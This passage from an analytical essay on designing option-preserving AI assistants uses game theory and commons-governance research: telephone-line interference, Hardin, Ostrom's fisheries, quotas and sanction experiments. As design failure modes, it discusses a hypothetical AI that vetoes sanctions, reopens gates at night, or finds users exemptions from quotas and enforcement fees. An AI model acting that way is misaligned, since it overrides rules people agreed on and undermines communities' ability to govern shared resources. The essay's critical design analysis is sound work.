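At 0.1, the neighbours hardly disturb each other, and restraint would leave half the available bands idle with little benefit. Both do best when they each use every band, so protecting each person's options separately also gives the group its best result.

At 0.8, mutual full use is so damaging that Ana does better by staying restrained while Ben exploits her (1.36 bits) than by retaliating (1.00 bit). Game theorists call this game Chicken. If the only choices are restraint and full use, the outcome is stable when one exploits and the other stays restrained. But real lines can divide their power in any proportion, and then the only stable outcome is the even division, which gives each 1.00 bit. Above 0.55 the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma, but Ana and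 Ben lose more than before if they fail to coordinate.

With less noise, weaker crosstalk can create the dilemma. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, the same formulas give a range of about 0.09 to 0.51. However, Leshem and Zehavi note that very strong interference need not reduce performance, because a receiver that doesn't treat the other signal as noise can identify and remove it. Similarly, people can plan around a neighbour whose habits are regular and easy to notice.

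All of this assumes Ana and Ben play only once. *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks* (2015) surveys networks that interact repeatedly, where the threat of punishment can restrain them.

Laufer and colleagues also studied unequal users, a case that resembles the mismatched pendulums. A user on a short line can drown out one on a long line without suffering anything in return, which they call the Bully game. It isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because the weak user has nothing to withhold, but the harm may be easy to avoid. In simulations with measured telephone lines, the short lines reached a target speed of 60 megabits per second using only high frequencies, which the long lines could not use. The long lines then did as well as if the short ones had been silent. This advantage disappeared when the short lines needed about 93% of their maximum speed.

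### From telephone lines to people with an AI

Neither paper connects the flock to the telephone lines, but a connection can be inferred from their shared mathematics. In both, each agent has a power budget, treats the others as noise, and reaches an equilibrium by iterative water-filling. That equilibrium can leave every telephone user with fewer bits than mutual restraint would, so in principle an equilibrium of empowerment can also leave every agent with less empowerment. This does not prove that the flock was in a dilemma. Each bird-like agent senses a single heading, so it has no second band to give up and would have to show restraint in some other way.

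The equilibrium in Ana's case concerns real actions, while the one in Shah and colleagues' model concerns hypothetical ones. Ana's modem really transmits in both bands. An agent in the flock only probes hypothetically, meaning the model calculates how much the agent's future would change if it tried various actions. Salge, Glackin and Polani make the same distinction for a single agent. When an agent in the flock chooses its real action, it assumes that all the others do nothing. So the equilibrium shows that no agent could raise its score by probing differently, but it doesn't rule out that an agent could gain by flying differently.

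This matters to a designer because the AI can model people as showing restraint without anyone giving anything up. If it assumes Ana and Ben probe both bands, it calculates 1.28 bits for each. If it assumes they respect an agreement, it calculates 1.73 bits for each, though neither has transmitted anything yet. As with the model of Ben's digging, part of the conflict may come from what the AI assumes about other people.

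The largest gap is that the agents in the flock serve themselves, with no AI guarding them. The case of the two lines suggests that the guardian's design would determine the outcome. If Ana and Ben each had an assistant that maximised its own user's bits, the assistants would play out the same dilemma and arrive at 1.28 bits.

A single AI responsible for both people could fail in a different way. Suppose both lines use both bands, and the AI refuses any restriction that reduces someone's options. It would refuse to restrict Ana alone, because that would reduce her options from 1.28 bits to 1.22, and it would refuse to restrict Ben alone for the same reason. If the AI considered both restrictions together, it would find that each person gains 0.45 bits.

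An AI that adds up individual scores would favor restricting both people here. If these bits went into Heitzig and Potham's present aggregate, with ξ = 1, the aggregate would rise from 0.28 under mutual full use to 0.48 when one person is restricted and 0.73 when both are. This is only an illustration, because their actual measure of power is different, but it weakens the charge, since the individual scores here do reflect the benefit of restraint.

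There is less evidence from trained assistants. Yang and colleagues generated 110 layouts in which people had to fetch a key before entering their goal. In 106 of them, an assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander. An assistant that maximised the sum of both people's empowerment raised the bystander's in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer goals as a result. Adding people to the objective can therefore move control from one person to another without creating the mutual gain that Ana and Ben get from restraint.

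### A checklist for a proposed design

1. Pick one specific form of restraint, such as keeping to a band or staying off the lake in spring. Using the AI's own measure of options, calculate each person's score when everyone restrains themselves, when nobody does, when only this person does, and when everyone else does.

2. Compare the four scores with the conditions that Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, use to define a social dilemma. Each person must prefer mutual restraint to three alternatives: no restraint, being exploited, and taking turns at exploiting each other. In addition, there must be either greed, so that exploiting a restrained partner pays, or fear, so that it is better to abandon restraint than to be exploited. A prisoner's dilemma has both, while Chicken has only greed.

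3. Make these comparisons within each person's scores, and not between people. Demir and colleagues give the example of a prisoner whose earlier conviction adds five years to every sentence. Her best outcome, five years, is worse than her partner's worst, three years, but both face the same dilemma.

4. In a larger group, look for a reversal of sign. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) describes the pattern: within a group, those who contribute less earn more, but groups that contribute more earn more. If contributing also pays within the group, there is no dilemma to solve.

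5. Repeat the calculation with weaker and stronger effects between people, and with different assumptions about what the others will do. A conflict that appears only at one setting may be real, as with the two bands, but the designer then needs to know whether the intended users live at that setting.

6. Measure what the group achieves separately from the individual scores. An order parameter or a total number of bits is not enough, since the flock with a leader would do well on the first and a group with one dominant member might do well on the second.

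7. Put the AI into the model and compare the result with the same group without it. Record every action that raises one person's long-run score while lowering another's, and check whether the AI rejects restrictions one at a time that would benefit everyone if it considered them together.

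## Shared resources and the length of the horizon

Telephone lines recover as soon as their users stop interfering with each other, but a lake's fish stock does not, because fish caught this year leave no young for next year. For a resource like the fish stock, whether an option count favours restraint depends largely on how many years the count covers.

### Hardin's pasture

The best-known account of the problem is *The Tragedy of the Commons* (Hardin, 1968), in which the ecologist Garrett Hardin asks the reader to picture a pasture open to all. Such a pasture is a commons, a resource that many can use and that overuse depletes. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps everything it earns but shares the damage from overgrazing with all the others. If the animal earns 1 and does 2 in damage, split evenly among ten herdsmen, he gains 1 and loses 0.2, so he adds it. The others reason the same way,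 and each added animal leaves the group 1 worse off.

Hardin thought a pasture like this could work for centuries while war, poaching and disease kept numbers down, but would fail once society became stable. He saw pollution as the same calculation in reverse, since a factory owner's share of the damage from his waste is smaller than the cost of treating it. Private property can protect a pasture, but air is hard to fence, and an owner whose land reaches the middle of a stream may even think he has a right to muddy it.

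His remedy is "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon by the majority of the people affected". Some of this coercion is outright prohibition, as with bank robbery. Some of it only changes prices. A parking meter lets a driver stay all day but makes it increasingly expensive. An option-preserving AI could accept the meter more easily, as it could a fine. The word "majority" is a bigger obstacle, since it means coercing people who voted against the rule. Hardin accepted that, and argued that an alternative to the commons need not be perfectly just to be preferable. (His proposals on population raise separate questions about individual rights.)

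### Communities that govern their own commons

In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom argues that some groups escape the trap by themselves and others don't, and that the useful question is why. She thought many readers claimed too much when they concluded that an outsider must impose either state control or private ownership.

Elinor Ostrom used a small game to show how outside control can fail. Two herders get 10 each if both show restraint and 0 each if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, he gets 11 and the other loses 1. A fine of 2 for overgrazing prevents it if the authority always fines the right person. But if the authority judges each herder correctly only 70% of the time, a herder with a restrained neighbour gets an average of 11 − 1.4 = 9.6 by overgrazing and 10 − 0.6 = 9.4 by showing restraint. Both herders overgraze again, and after fines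 they average −1.4 each instead of 0. The authority has to be right more than 75% of the time for the fine to work. Dividing the meadow can also fail, because if the rain falls on a different half each year, each herder may run out of grass in turn.

Ostrom's alternative was to let the herders negotiate their own contract and pay someone to enforce it. They use the same meadow every year and watch each other, so they usually know more than a distant official. An AI that set quotas from outside would have the same disadvantage as the official unless its information were as good as the herders'.

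SES Library's *Alanya Coastal Fishery* describes about 100 net fishers with 45 small boats in Alanya, on Turkey's Mediterranean coast, in the late 1970s. From 1960 onwards, a growing number of crews had crowded the best sites and set their nets so close together that they cut off each other's fish. Over some 15 years the fishers developed their own lottery. Each September they met in a coffee house, listed the good sites, spaced so that the nets would not interfere, and drew lots. Each boat moved one site east every day until January, then one site west each day when the fish turned back. In 1983 there were 34 sites for 37 boats, and crews who drew no site waited their turn. The fishers left a copy of the agreement with the mayor and the local police, but it was not legally binding. They enforced it mainly through social pressure, and sometimes with threats of violence.

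Each day, the lottery gave a crew at most one site, so the crew had 0 bits of choice about where to set its nets. A free choice among 34 sites would be about 5 bits. But before the lottery, a crew that picked a good site could not stop another crew from netting the fish first, so many of those options were unreliable.

Alanya is good evidence that fishers can settle a conflict without an outside ruler. It is weaker evidence about depletion, because the rotation determines who fishes where but does not limit the catch. Kaivanto (2018) adds that where some sites yield far more than others, site lotteries do not enforce themselves unless other features of the arrangement make cheating unattractive.

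### Ostrom's design principles

In her Nobel lecture, *Polycentric Governance of Complex Economic Systems*, Ostrom recalls that she first looked for specific rules that successful communities had in common, but the rules varied too much. Her team had found 27 kinds of rule about who may use a resource and 112 about what users may do. She then looked for broader regularities, which she called design principles, though she later thought "best practices" might have confused fewer readers.

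Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the eight design principles on 77 cases from the literature. For each case they recorded whether the community had managed its resource successfully and, where the source gave enough detail, whether each principle was present. They split three of the principles in two.

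| Principle | Present in successes | Present in failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1A. It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| 1B. The resource has clear boundaries | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| 2A. Rules on use fit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| 2B. Users' benefits are in proportion to what they put in | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| 3. Most people affected by the rules can help change them | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
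| 4A. Monitors check the resource and its users | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| 4B. The monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| 5. Sanctions are graduated | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| 6. Users can resolve conflicts quickly and cheaply | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| 7. Outside authorities do not challenge the users' right to make rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| 8. Governance has several nested layers | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

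Every principle is more common among the successes, and the difference is largest for monitors who answer to the users. But these are correlations, and causation may run the other way. Cox and colleagues cite a study of Indian forests in which villages with guards had worse forests, probably because villages hire guards when a forest is already in trouble. They recommend treating the principles as factors that make success more likely, and are unsure whether the principles apply to systems much larger than a community.

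An AI that protects each person's options separately could object to several of these principles. Clear rules about who may fish exclude outsiders, and limits on use restrict the members. Taking part in decisions gives a member some control, but an individual score may barely reflect it, as with the vote on the dam. An AI that overrode a village's catch limit would also be the outside authority in principle 7.

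Imposing a good rule from outside can also backfire. Ostrom reports an experiment in Colombia in which villagers decided how much to take from an imaginary forest. In five villages, they could talk face to face between rounds. In five others, a new regulation set the limit that was best for the group, with a 1 in 16 chance of inspection and a penalty for taking more. The villagers under the regulation took more than those who had only talked.

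### Four fishers on a lake

Suppose four fishers share a lake that holds 16 tonnes of fish. Each fisher may take 0, 1, 2 or 3 tonnes per season. Whatever they leave doubles before the next season, up to 16 tonnes. If there is too little for everyone, they split it equally. Only whole tonnes count as options.

When access is free and everyone takes the maximum, each fisher starts with four options, or 2 bits. Together they take 12 tonnes, and the remaining 4 grow to 8. In the second season each can take at most 2 tonnes, which leaves three options, or 1.58 bits. They then empty the lake. A quota of 2 tonnes limits each fisher to 1.58 bits from the start, but the group leaves 8 tonnes every season and the lake refills.

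| Season | Stock with free access | Bits each | Total so far | Stock with quota | Bits each | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 16 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.58 | 3.58 | 16 | 1.58 | 3.17 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3.58 | 16 | 1.58 | 4.75 |

An AI with a horizon of two seasons therefore favours free access, and one with a horizon of three favours the quota.

If the AI discounts the future instead of stopping at a horizon, let γ be the weight of each season relative to the one before. Over an unlimited future, each fisher's total is:

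Free access: 2 + 1.58γ

Quota: 1.58 / (1 − γ)

The quota does better if γ is above about 0.40. This agrees with a general result from economics that users who are impatient enough will deplete what they share. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of AI agents sharing a resource, cites this result.

The threshold of 0.40 applies to a whole season, so it is harder to meet than it sounds if an AI discounts over short steps. With one season a year, an AI that discounts by 0.99 per step would support the quota if its steps were months, but free access if they were days.

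Heitzig and Potham expect their AI to manage resources sustainably. One of their axioms, impatience, works against this, because it requires the score to rise when power is moved to an earlier date. But their formula also penalises an uneven path. With the bits from the lake example in their formula and ξ, η and ρ all set to 1, the threshold falls from 0.40 to about 0.30, because the formula gives heavy weight to seasons with no options. This supports their expectation for one simple lake, provided the AI counts everyone who fishes there.

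### One exempt fisher

Suppose Ben is one of the four, and his assistant finds him an exemption from the quota. He takes 3 tonnes a season while the others keep to 2, so together they take 9. The stock falls from 16 tonnes to 14, then 10, then 2. Ben has 2 bits in each of the first three seasons, or 6 in total, compared with 4.75 under the quota. In the fourth season only half a tonne is left for each fisher, so nobody can choose between whole tonnes, and after that the lake is empty. His total after four seasons is therefore still 6 bits, less than the 6.34 he would have had under the quota.

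The other three lose nothing in the first three seasons, since they can still take up to 2 tonnes. Over those three seasons, even an AI that added up everyone's bits would prefer the exemption, by 20.3 bits to 19.0. Over four seasons it would switch to the quota, as Ben's assistant would.

The two AIs diverge as the group grows. Suppose the lake has a capacity of 4 tonnes per fisher, and only Ben is exempt. Whatever the size of the group, the lake is 0, 2, 6, 14 and 30 tonnes short of full at the start of successive seasons, so a bigger lake lasts longer.

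| Fishers | Seasons before the fish run out | Shortest horizon at which the quota is better for Ben | γ above which the quota is better for Ben | γ above which the quota is better for the group's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 8 | 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 5 | 7 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| 64 | 7 | 9 | 0.80 | 0.46 |
| 1,024 | 11 | 14 | 0.87 | 0.47 |

An AI that counts everyone's losses never needs a γ above 0.5, however large the group, because every fisher loses options in the collapse. Ben's assistant counts only Ben's loss, so the γ it needs rises towards 1 as the group grows. Personal assistants, like the one Yang and colleagues trained, are usually in this position.

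The horizon in the table grows slowly, so 20 seasons may be enough for almost any lake where the quota has no slack and Ben's extra tonne always starts a decline. But if one of the other three fishers is semi-retired and takes only 1 tonne, the group takes 8 tonnes even with Ben's exemption, and the lake refills every season. Ben then has 2 bits a season for ever instead of 1.58, and no horizon is long enough to make the quota better for him.

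*Cooperation, Competition, and Common Pool Resources in Mean Field Games* (2025) models a population so large that one person's catch has no noticeable effect on the stock. Many real fisheries may be closer to this case. Nobody in such a population can save the fish alone, so an assistant that serves one person has no reason to recommend restraint, however far ahead it plans.

The damage comes when other people have the same kind of assistant. If all four fishers get exemptions, each assistant predicts 6 bits for its user over three seasons, but each user gets 3.58. A designer could prevent this by having the assistant evaluate an exemption as if everyone in the same position would get one too. Over three seasons, it would then compare 3.58 bits with 4.75 and keep Ben in the quota. Extending the assistant's horizon would not have the same effect.

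### Is the quota a loss or a gain?

The quota leaves each fisher with 0.42 bits less than in the first season of free access, but 1.58 bits more than in the third. Whether it counts as a loss or a gain therefore depends on which season is the baseline.

If the baseline is the starting situation, a full lake and no rule, the quota counts as a loss of 0.42 bits every season, even after it has saved the fish. If the baseline is what would have happened without the quota, the quota counts as a loss in the first season, makes no difference in the second, and counts as a gain in every season after that.

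The stepwise baseline of Krakovna and colleagues, which leaves out only the AI's latest action, gives a third result for the fishers' options. Suppose the AI renews the quota each season, and the quota lapses if the AI does nothing. One projection includes the latest renewal and the other leaves it out. Both assume that the AI does nothing afterwards, so the renewal only delays the collapse by one season. With the renewal, each fisher has 0.42 bits less this season, 0.42 more in the next and 1.58 more in the one after that. From then on, the lake is empty in both projections.

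An AI that compared the two projections only at three seasons ahead would therefore find no difference and miss the benefit of the quota. Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by averaging over all later times, giving more weight to nearer ones. They ignore gains only after taking that average, so a later gain can cancel an earlier loss. If the AI ignored gains season by season, it would record only the loss of 0.42 bits.

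All these projections depend on what the fishers would do without a quota. If custom would keep everyone at 2 tonnes anyway, free access gives them 2 bits every season and the quota is a loss at any horizon. Hardin predicts collapse, but Ostrom's cases show that outcomes vary between communities, so the AI needs evidence about this group.

An AI that always assumed collapse would also be too willing to accept strict rules. A quota of 1 tonne gives each fisher 1 bit a season, which is better than free access over four seasons or more. But a quota of 2 tonnes also keeps the lake full, and it leaves everyone more choice. The AI should therefore compare a proposed rule with other rules the group could adopt, as well as with no rule.

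Heitzig and Potham mention the starting value of long-term power as another possible baseline. The AI would be forbidden to let long-term power fall below it. If the fishers already have a working quota, this rule would stop the AI from undermining it. If the lake is heading for collapse, the starting value already accounts for that collapse, and the AI could satisfy the rule by doing nothing.

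## Sanctions on defectors

A fishing quota keeps a lake stocked only if crews obey it, and some crews obey only if they would lose something by disobeying. A sanction is a penalty or loss of options that a group imposes on a defector. The group might fine a crew, shut a farmer's water gate or cancel a boat's licence. In each case an identifiable person or crew loses something on a particular day, while the benefit comes later and is spread in small shares among everyone who can now rely on the rule.

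An AI that protects options moment by moment will tend to resist a sanction when it is time to impose it, because the defection has already happened and the only immediate effect is that somebody loses options. But if people expect the AI to block the sanction, the threat of it won't deter them from defecting. The AI can undermine deterrence in this way even if it never objects to the rule itself.

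### The threat and its use

Suppose the members of a water association clear the channel each spring, and anyone who stays at home loses the use of his gate for the following season. Without this rule, a member, Ben, can dig or stay at home this season and have a wet or dry field next season, which gives him four combinations, or 2 bits. The rule removes one combination, staying at home and then having a wet field, which leaves him 1.58 bits. An AI that judged the rule before digging day would count a loss of 0.42 bits. If Ben stays at home and the AI judges the sanction only when it falls due, his options for the season drop from two to one, and the AI counts a loss of 1 bit.

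Most of the rule's value comes from the threat. If every member believes it, everyone digs and nobody loses a gate. Suppose a household gains 1 point by staying at home, as in the example of Ana and Ben, and loses 4 points if it goes a season without water. The threat then deters anyone who thinks the chance of losing water is greater than one in four.

An AI can change that chance by refusing to help, such as by not shutting Ben's gate. If the association can send someone with a spanner instead, and succeeds half the time, Ben's expected loss is still 2 points, so he digs. If only the AI can operate the gate, its refusal is a veto. The AI might also actively shield Ben by reopening the gate at night or filing appeals until the season is over. If this blocks nine sanctions in ten, his expected loss is 0.4 points and he does better by staying at home.

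A warning can strengthen a sanction or undermine it. Telling Ben in March that he will lose his water if he is absent strengthens the threat and takes nothing from him, but telling him after an absence which day the inspector is coming helps him escape the penalty. A designer who simply allows the AI to inform users about sanctions allows both kinds of warning.

The AI's caution could also hinder enforcement before anyone breaks a rule. Heitzig and Potham hypothesize, without formal analysis, that their AI will be especially reluctant to give people the means to harm others, because it is averse to inequality of power. A remote lock on every member's gate is one such means, so this reluctance could keep an association from getting the tool it needs to enforce its rules.

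### What the formula allows

Heitzig and Potham's present aggregate, P, can be used to calculate which sanctions their AI would accept. Each person adds 2^(−ξ × bits) to a sum, and P falls as the sum rises. With ξ = 2, a person with 2 bits adds 1/16, a person with 1 bit adds 1/4, and a person with 0 bits adds 1. Ten people with 2 bits each add a total of 0.625, which makes P about 0.68.

If the group cuts an offender to 0 bits, his term alone is 1, so P falls below 0 however much the other nine gain. If they gain nothing, P is −0.64, and with βᵣ = 5, an AI that considered only that season would be about 98 times as likely to leave the offender alone as to exclude him.

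If the sanction instead leaves the offender with 1 bit, his term rises to 0.25, and the AI accepts the sanction when each of the other nine gains more than about 0.29 bits, or 22% more options.

Heitzig and Potham state the limit as a corollary. If *k* is at most 2^ξ − 1, no gains to *k* others who start at 1 bit can make up for taking one person's last bit. This is because these *k* + 1 people together add at most 1 to the sum before the sanction, and the offender alone adds 1 afterwards. With ξ = 2, the gains of three others can never justify the loss, but the gains of four can if each gains more than 1 bit.

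By the same reasoning, gains to the others in a group of equals can offset a larger cut of *c* bits to one member only if the group has more than 2^(ξc) people. With ξ = 2, they can offset the exclusion of someone who had 2 bits only in a group of at least 17. In an association of fifty, gains of about 0.26 bits to each of the others are enough. The formula protects the individual absolutely in a small group but much less in a large one, so a designer who tests only groups of ten will overestimate the protection it gives in larger groups.

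### How long a sanction takes to pay off

In the long-term measure, L, later benefits can make up for a present loss. With η = ρ = 1 and no discounting, L depends only on the total of the seasonal sums, and a lower total is better. An ordinary season with ten people at 2 bits adds 0.625 to this total. A season in which the group excludes one of them adds 1.5625, which is 0.9375 more. If the exclusion makes the rule credible and everyone has 2.5 bits from then on, each later season adds 0.3125, which is 0.3125 less than an ordinary season. Three such seasons exactly offset the exclusion, and after a fourth the total is lower than it would have been without it.

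The next table compares sanctions of different severity that last one season.

| Bits left to the offender | Gain that each of the other nine needs in the same season | Later seasons at 2.5 bits needed to repay it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.08 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.29 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 2 |
| 0 | No gain is enough | 3 |

A sanction's benefits outweigh its harm sooner when it prevents a decline. If everyone would otherwise fall to 1.5 bits from the next season, and the exclusion keeps them at 2, its benefits make up for its harm by the second season after it, because the formula gives more weight to losses among people who have little.

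Discounting, by contrast, makes the exclusion less worthwhile. Even over an unlimited future, it is worthwhile only if each season has more than 0.75 times the weight of the one before. As with the fishing quota, an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 per month would accept the exclusion, but one with a factor of 0.99 per day would not.

A fixed end date can remove the threat of exclusion entirely. Suppose the AI will run the gates for five seasons. In each of the last three, too few seasons remain for the benefits of an exclusion to make up for its harm, so the AI would block it. Members who know this have no reason to dig in those seasons, so an exclusion in the second season would no longer lead to three good ones. The AI would therefore block that exclusion too, and, for the same reason, any exclusion in the first season. The threat fails to deter members from the beginning, even though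 the AI initially looks five seasons ahead.

This depends on how the AI models people's reactions. Heitzig and Potham assume that people cannot observe the AI's policy but may adapt to its past actions. Their AI could therefore foresee that blocking one sanction will encourage other members to defect, but only if someone has included that reaction in its model. Otherwise, its calculation will leave out the three better seasons.

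### Punishing by withdrawing cooperation

Ana can punish Ben without touching his gate, by staying at home herself next time. Game theorists call this a trigger strategy: a player cooperates until the other defects, and then punishes. *Applications of Repeated Games in Wireless Networks* gives the condition under which permanent punishment deters:

δ ≥ (defection − cooperation) / (defection − punishment)

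Here δ is the weight of each round relative to the one before, and the words stand for a player's payoff in each case. Ben gets 2 points in the season he defects, 1 when both dig and 0 when neither does, so the threat works if δ is at least 1/2.

This assumes that Ana never digs again. Under a forgiving strategy, she would cooperate again after a set number of seasons. Three seasons of punishment are enough to deter Ben if δ is at least 0.54, and two are enough if it is at least 0.62. One season is never enough if he discounts the future at all, because he gains 1 point now and loses 1 point later. An AI that reconciled the neighbours after a single season would therefore make defection profitable, even though it would seem to be doing both a kindness.

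Mistakes are a good reason for some leniency. Ben may have been ill, or Ana may have misread who was at the channel. The survey describes "generosity", or tolerating some apparent defections, as one way to keep such errors from destroying cooperation. Before Ana reacted, an assistant could establish what had happened, which could protect an innocent neighbour without weakening the threat to a guilty one.

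In larger groups, withdrawing cooperation is a poorly targeted sanction. If 49 households stop digging because one stayed at home, they mostly punish each other. Roberts (2013), in *When Punishment Pays*, argues that reciprocity breaks down in groups of more than two, whereas punishing the individual free-rider can make it in his interest to cooperate. If cooperation then rises enough, even the punisher gains more than he lost by punishing.

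### Laboratory groups with and without sanctions

*Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) compared agreements without sanctions, sanctions without agreements, and the two together. Each round, eight players divided tokens between an activity with a fixed return and a shared resource. The group earned most if it put 36 tokens into the resource. Game theory predicted that self-interested players would put in 64 and earn 39% of the maximum. In some versions, after ten rounds players could pay a fee to fine another player, identified only by a computer number.

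*Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) gives results for players with 25 tokens a round, who could overuse the resource more than players with 10 could.

| What the players could do | Share of the maximum gain | Share left after fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
| Neither talk nor sanction | 21% | 21% |
| Sanction only | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
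| Talk once and use sanctions imposed by the experimenter | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then adopt sanctions by vote | 93% | 90% |

Players who could sanction each other without discussion ended up worse off than players who had no sanctions. They fined each other too much, and some apparently fined people whom they suspected of having fined them. An AI that blocked those fines would have helped the group. Groups that discussed a plan and voted for sanctions did far better, and their members broke the agreement only 4% of the time. Such groups may have been more cooperative to begin with, so the vote may not fully explain their success.

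Ostrom describes an experiment in which Moir (1995) told players exactly which joint strategy would earn the group the most, but this information changed their behaviour for only one round. This is some evidence that an AI could not replace sanctions just by explaining to people what would be best for all of them.

In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) tested whether people would punish even without a material reason. They had 112 students play in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens a round, and each token contributed to a common project paid 0.4 tokens to every member. Contributing a token therefore lost the contributor 0.6 tokens but earned the group 1.6 in total.

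All of them played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, in varying order. In the rounds with punishment, players saw what each member had contributed and could assign punishment points. Each point reduced the target's earnings for the round by 10%. Giving one person one point cost the punisher 1 token, and giving ten points cost 30. Nobody could recognise a player from one round to the next, and everyone knew when the ten rounds would end. Purely selfish players would never punish under these conditions, so they would never contribute either.

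| Average contribution out of 20 | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New groups every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

The switch between the two halves is the closest experimental counterpart to an AI that starts blocking sanctions. When players lost the ability to punish, contributions dropped immediately. In the groups with changing members, they fell from around 12 tokens to slightly below 2 within eight rounds. When players gained the ability to punish, contributions jumped in the next round, before anyone could use it, so the threat of punishment must have caused the jump.

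Contributions also stayed high in the last round, when a punisher could gain nothing from better behaviour later. Fehr and Gächter's explanation is that free-riding makes contributors angry enough to punish at their own expense, and that free-riders expect this. An AI that judges each sanction by its consequences has no such anger, so if it takes over the gates from the villagers, free-riders may no longer believe the threat of punishment.

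Sigmund (2007) describes a later experiment by the same pair, in which players played six rounds without punishment and then six with it. Contributions rose quickly to almost 100%, even when players knew they would never meet anyone twice.

In all these experiments, the sanctions took money, and nobody lost the right to play the next round. The results are therefore better evidence for fines than for exclusion, and they give no reason to think that a group must be able to reduce a member to 0 bits.

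### When punishment costs more than it brings

Punishment raises contributions more reliably than it raises income. In the ten-round games that Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) ran, players would have earned more in every round without punishment. In their fifty-round games, the gains from cooperation eventually exceeded the costs of punishment, so an AI that judged punishment after a few rounds would have stopped it too early. *Optimizing the social utility of judicial punishment* also cites evidence that punishment can raise all players' average profit over many rounds.

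But real punishment can also damage what people need for the next round. Rockenbach and Wolff (2017) imagine a hunter who ambushes a lazy companion. Both then have less energy for the next day's hunt, so the catch is smaller and everyone eats less. Since groups tend to punish most heavily at the start, such losses might cancel the benefits of a long horizon. This is a reason to choose sanctions that preserve people's ability to contribute. A farmer who loses his water for a season may be unable to pay his dues afterwards, while two extra days of digging would penalise him and help clear the channel.

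### Choosing to live under sanctions

Experimenters imposed punishment in most of these games. *Endogenous Institution Choice in Social Dilemmas* (Gürerk, 2007) reports a study by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach in which players chose before each round between a community where members could reward and punish each other and one where they could do neither. Most players avoided the sanctioning community at first. Those who joined it and were determined to cooperate punished free-riders harshly, which initially made the community poorer. It later became the more profitable of the two, and almost everyone moved there. By the end, nearly all of its members contributed everything they had, and the threat of punishment had made punishing unnecessary.

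Early on, members of that community lost a lot of income and gained little. An AI that intervened then would have prevented an arrangement that nearly everyone later chose. Better information might shorten this bad period. When Gürerk showed new players the results of earlier ones, they joined a punishing community more readily, reached full cooperation sooner and punished less. An assistant could easily show people similar results.

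A designer who dislikes removing options may prefer rewards, which only add them. Gürerk also tested a community that could reward but not punish. Contributions began fairly high and then declined, perhaps because contributors mostly rewarded each other and left the free-riders alone. When team leaders chose between rewards and punishment, almost all of them preferred rewards at first, but most eventually switched to punishment, and cooperation under rewards broke down completely.

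### Paying for enforcement

Enforcement is also a burden, and a member who digs but never helps to punish those who stay at home is free-riding on the enforcers. In *The evolution of sanctioning institutions* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2015), 238 students played fifty rounds in 18 separate groups. Each round they could stay out or join one of three games: one without punishment, one in which players punished defectors directly, or one in which players paid into a punishment fund in advance.

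In nine groups, the fund fined only people who did not contribute to the common project, and it did not become established in any of these groups. In the other nine, it also fined people who contributed to the project but not to the fund, and it became established in six. When everyone cooperated and paid for the fund, each player earned 1.5 units, compared with 2 where players punished directly. The fund survived despite this cost because nobody could use it without paying. An AI could therefore disable enforcement without changing any sanction, by finding each user an exemption from the enforcement fee.

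How enforcers are paid also matters. Ostrom discusses a model of irrigation in which monitors hold water theft in check only if the reward for catching a thief covers the cost of looking for him. *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* reports an experiment with 950 people in which one player could keep $20 or split it equally with another, and in some versions a third player could take $5 or $10 from the first. But cooperation suffered when the third player earned a bonus for punishing. An association would probably do better to pay its inspector a salary than a share of the fines.

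### Starting small

Graduated sanctions start mild and become more severe if a person offends again or does serious damage. An association might start with a warning, then require an extra day of digging, and close the gate only after several offences. Small penalties allow for honest mistakes and show everyone that somebody is watching.

In the review of 77 communities described in the previous section, graduated sanctions were more common among the successes, though the difference was much smaller than for monitors who answer to the users. Evidence from Nepal is consistent with this. Ostrom summarises a study of 150 irrigation systems there by Lam (1998), which found that systems governed by farmers were in better condition, delivered more water and grew more food than government systems, after adjusting for terrain and size. Farmers in such systems can monitor each other and sanction rule-breakers,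 but the study compared whole systems of governance, so it cannot isolate the effect of sanctions.

Heitzig and Potham's formula also favours mild penalties. With the numbers used above, five seasons at 1 bit count no more heavily than one season at 0 bits. An AI using the formula would object much less to the lower penalties on a graduated scale than to the highest one.

Permitting only the lower steps may sometimes be enough. Kube and Traxler (2009) studied legal penalties too weak to deter anyone on their own. People punished each other less when these penalties were in place, but compliance still rose and enforcement cost less overall. However, a persistent offender may treat the penalty as a price. If staying at home saves Ben 1 point each spring and the highest fine the AI will allow is half a point, he'll pay it every year. The association therefore needs at least one penalty larger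 than the gain from defecting, and members must believe that the AI will not block it.

### Stopping the defector first

Defenders of option preservation can reasonably reply that defection shrinks other people's options, so an AI that consistently protected everyone's options would restrain the defector before the group needed any sanction.

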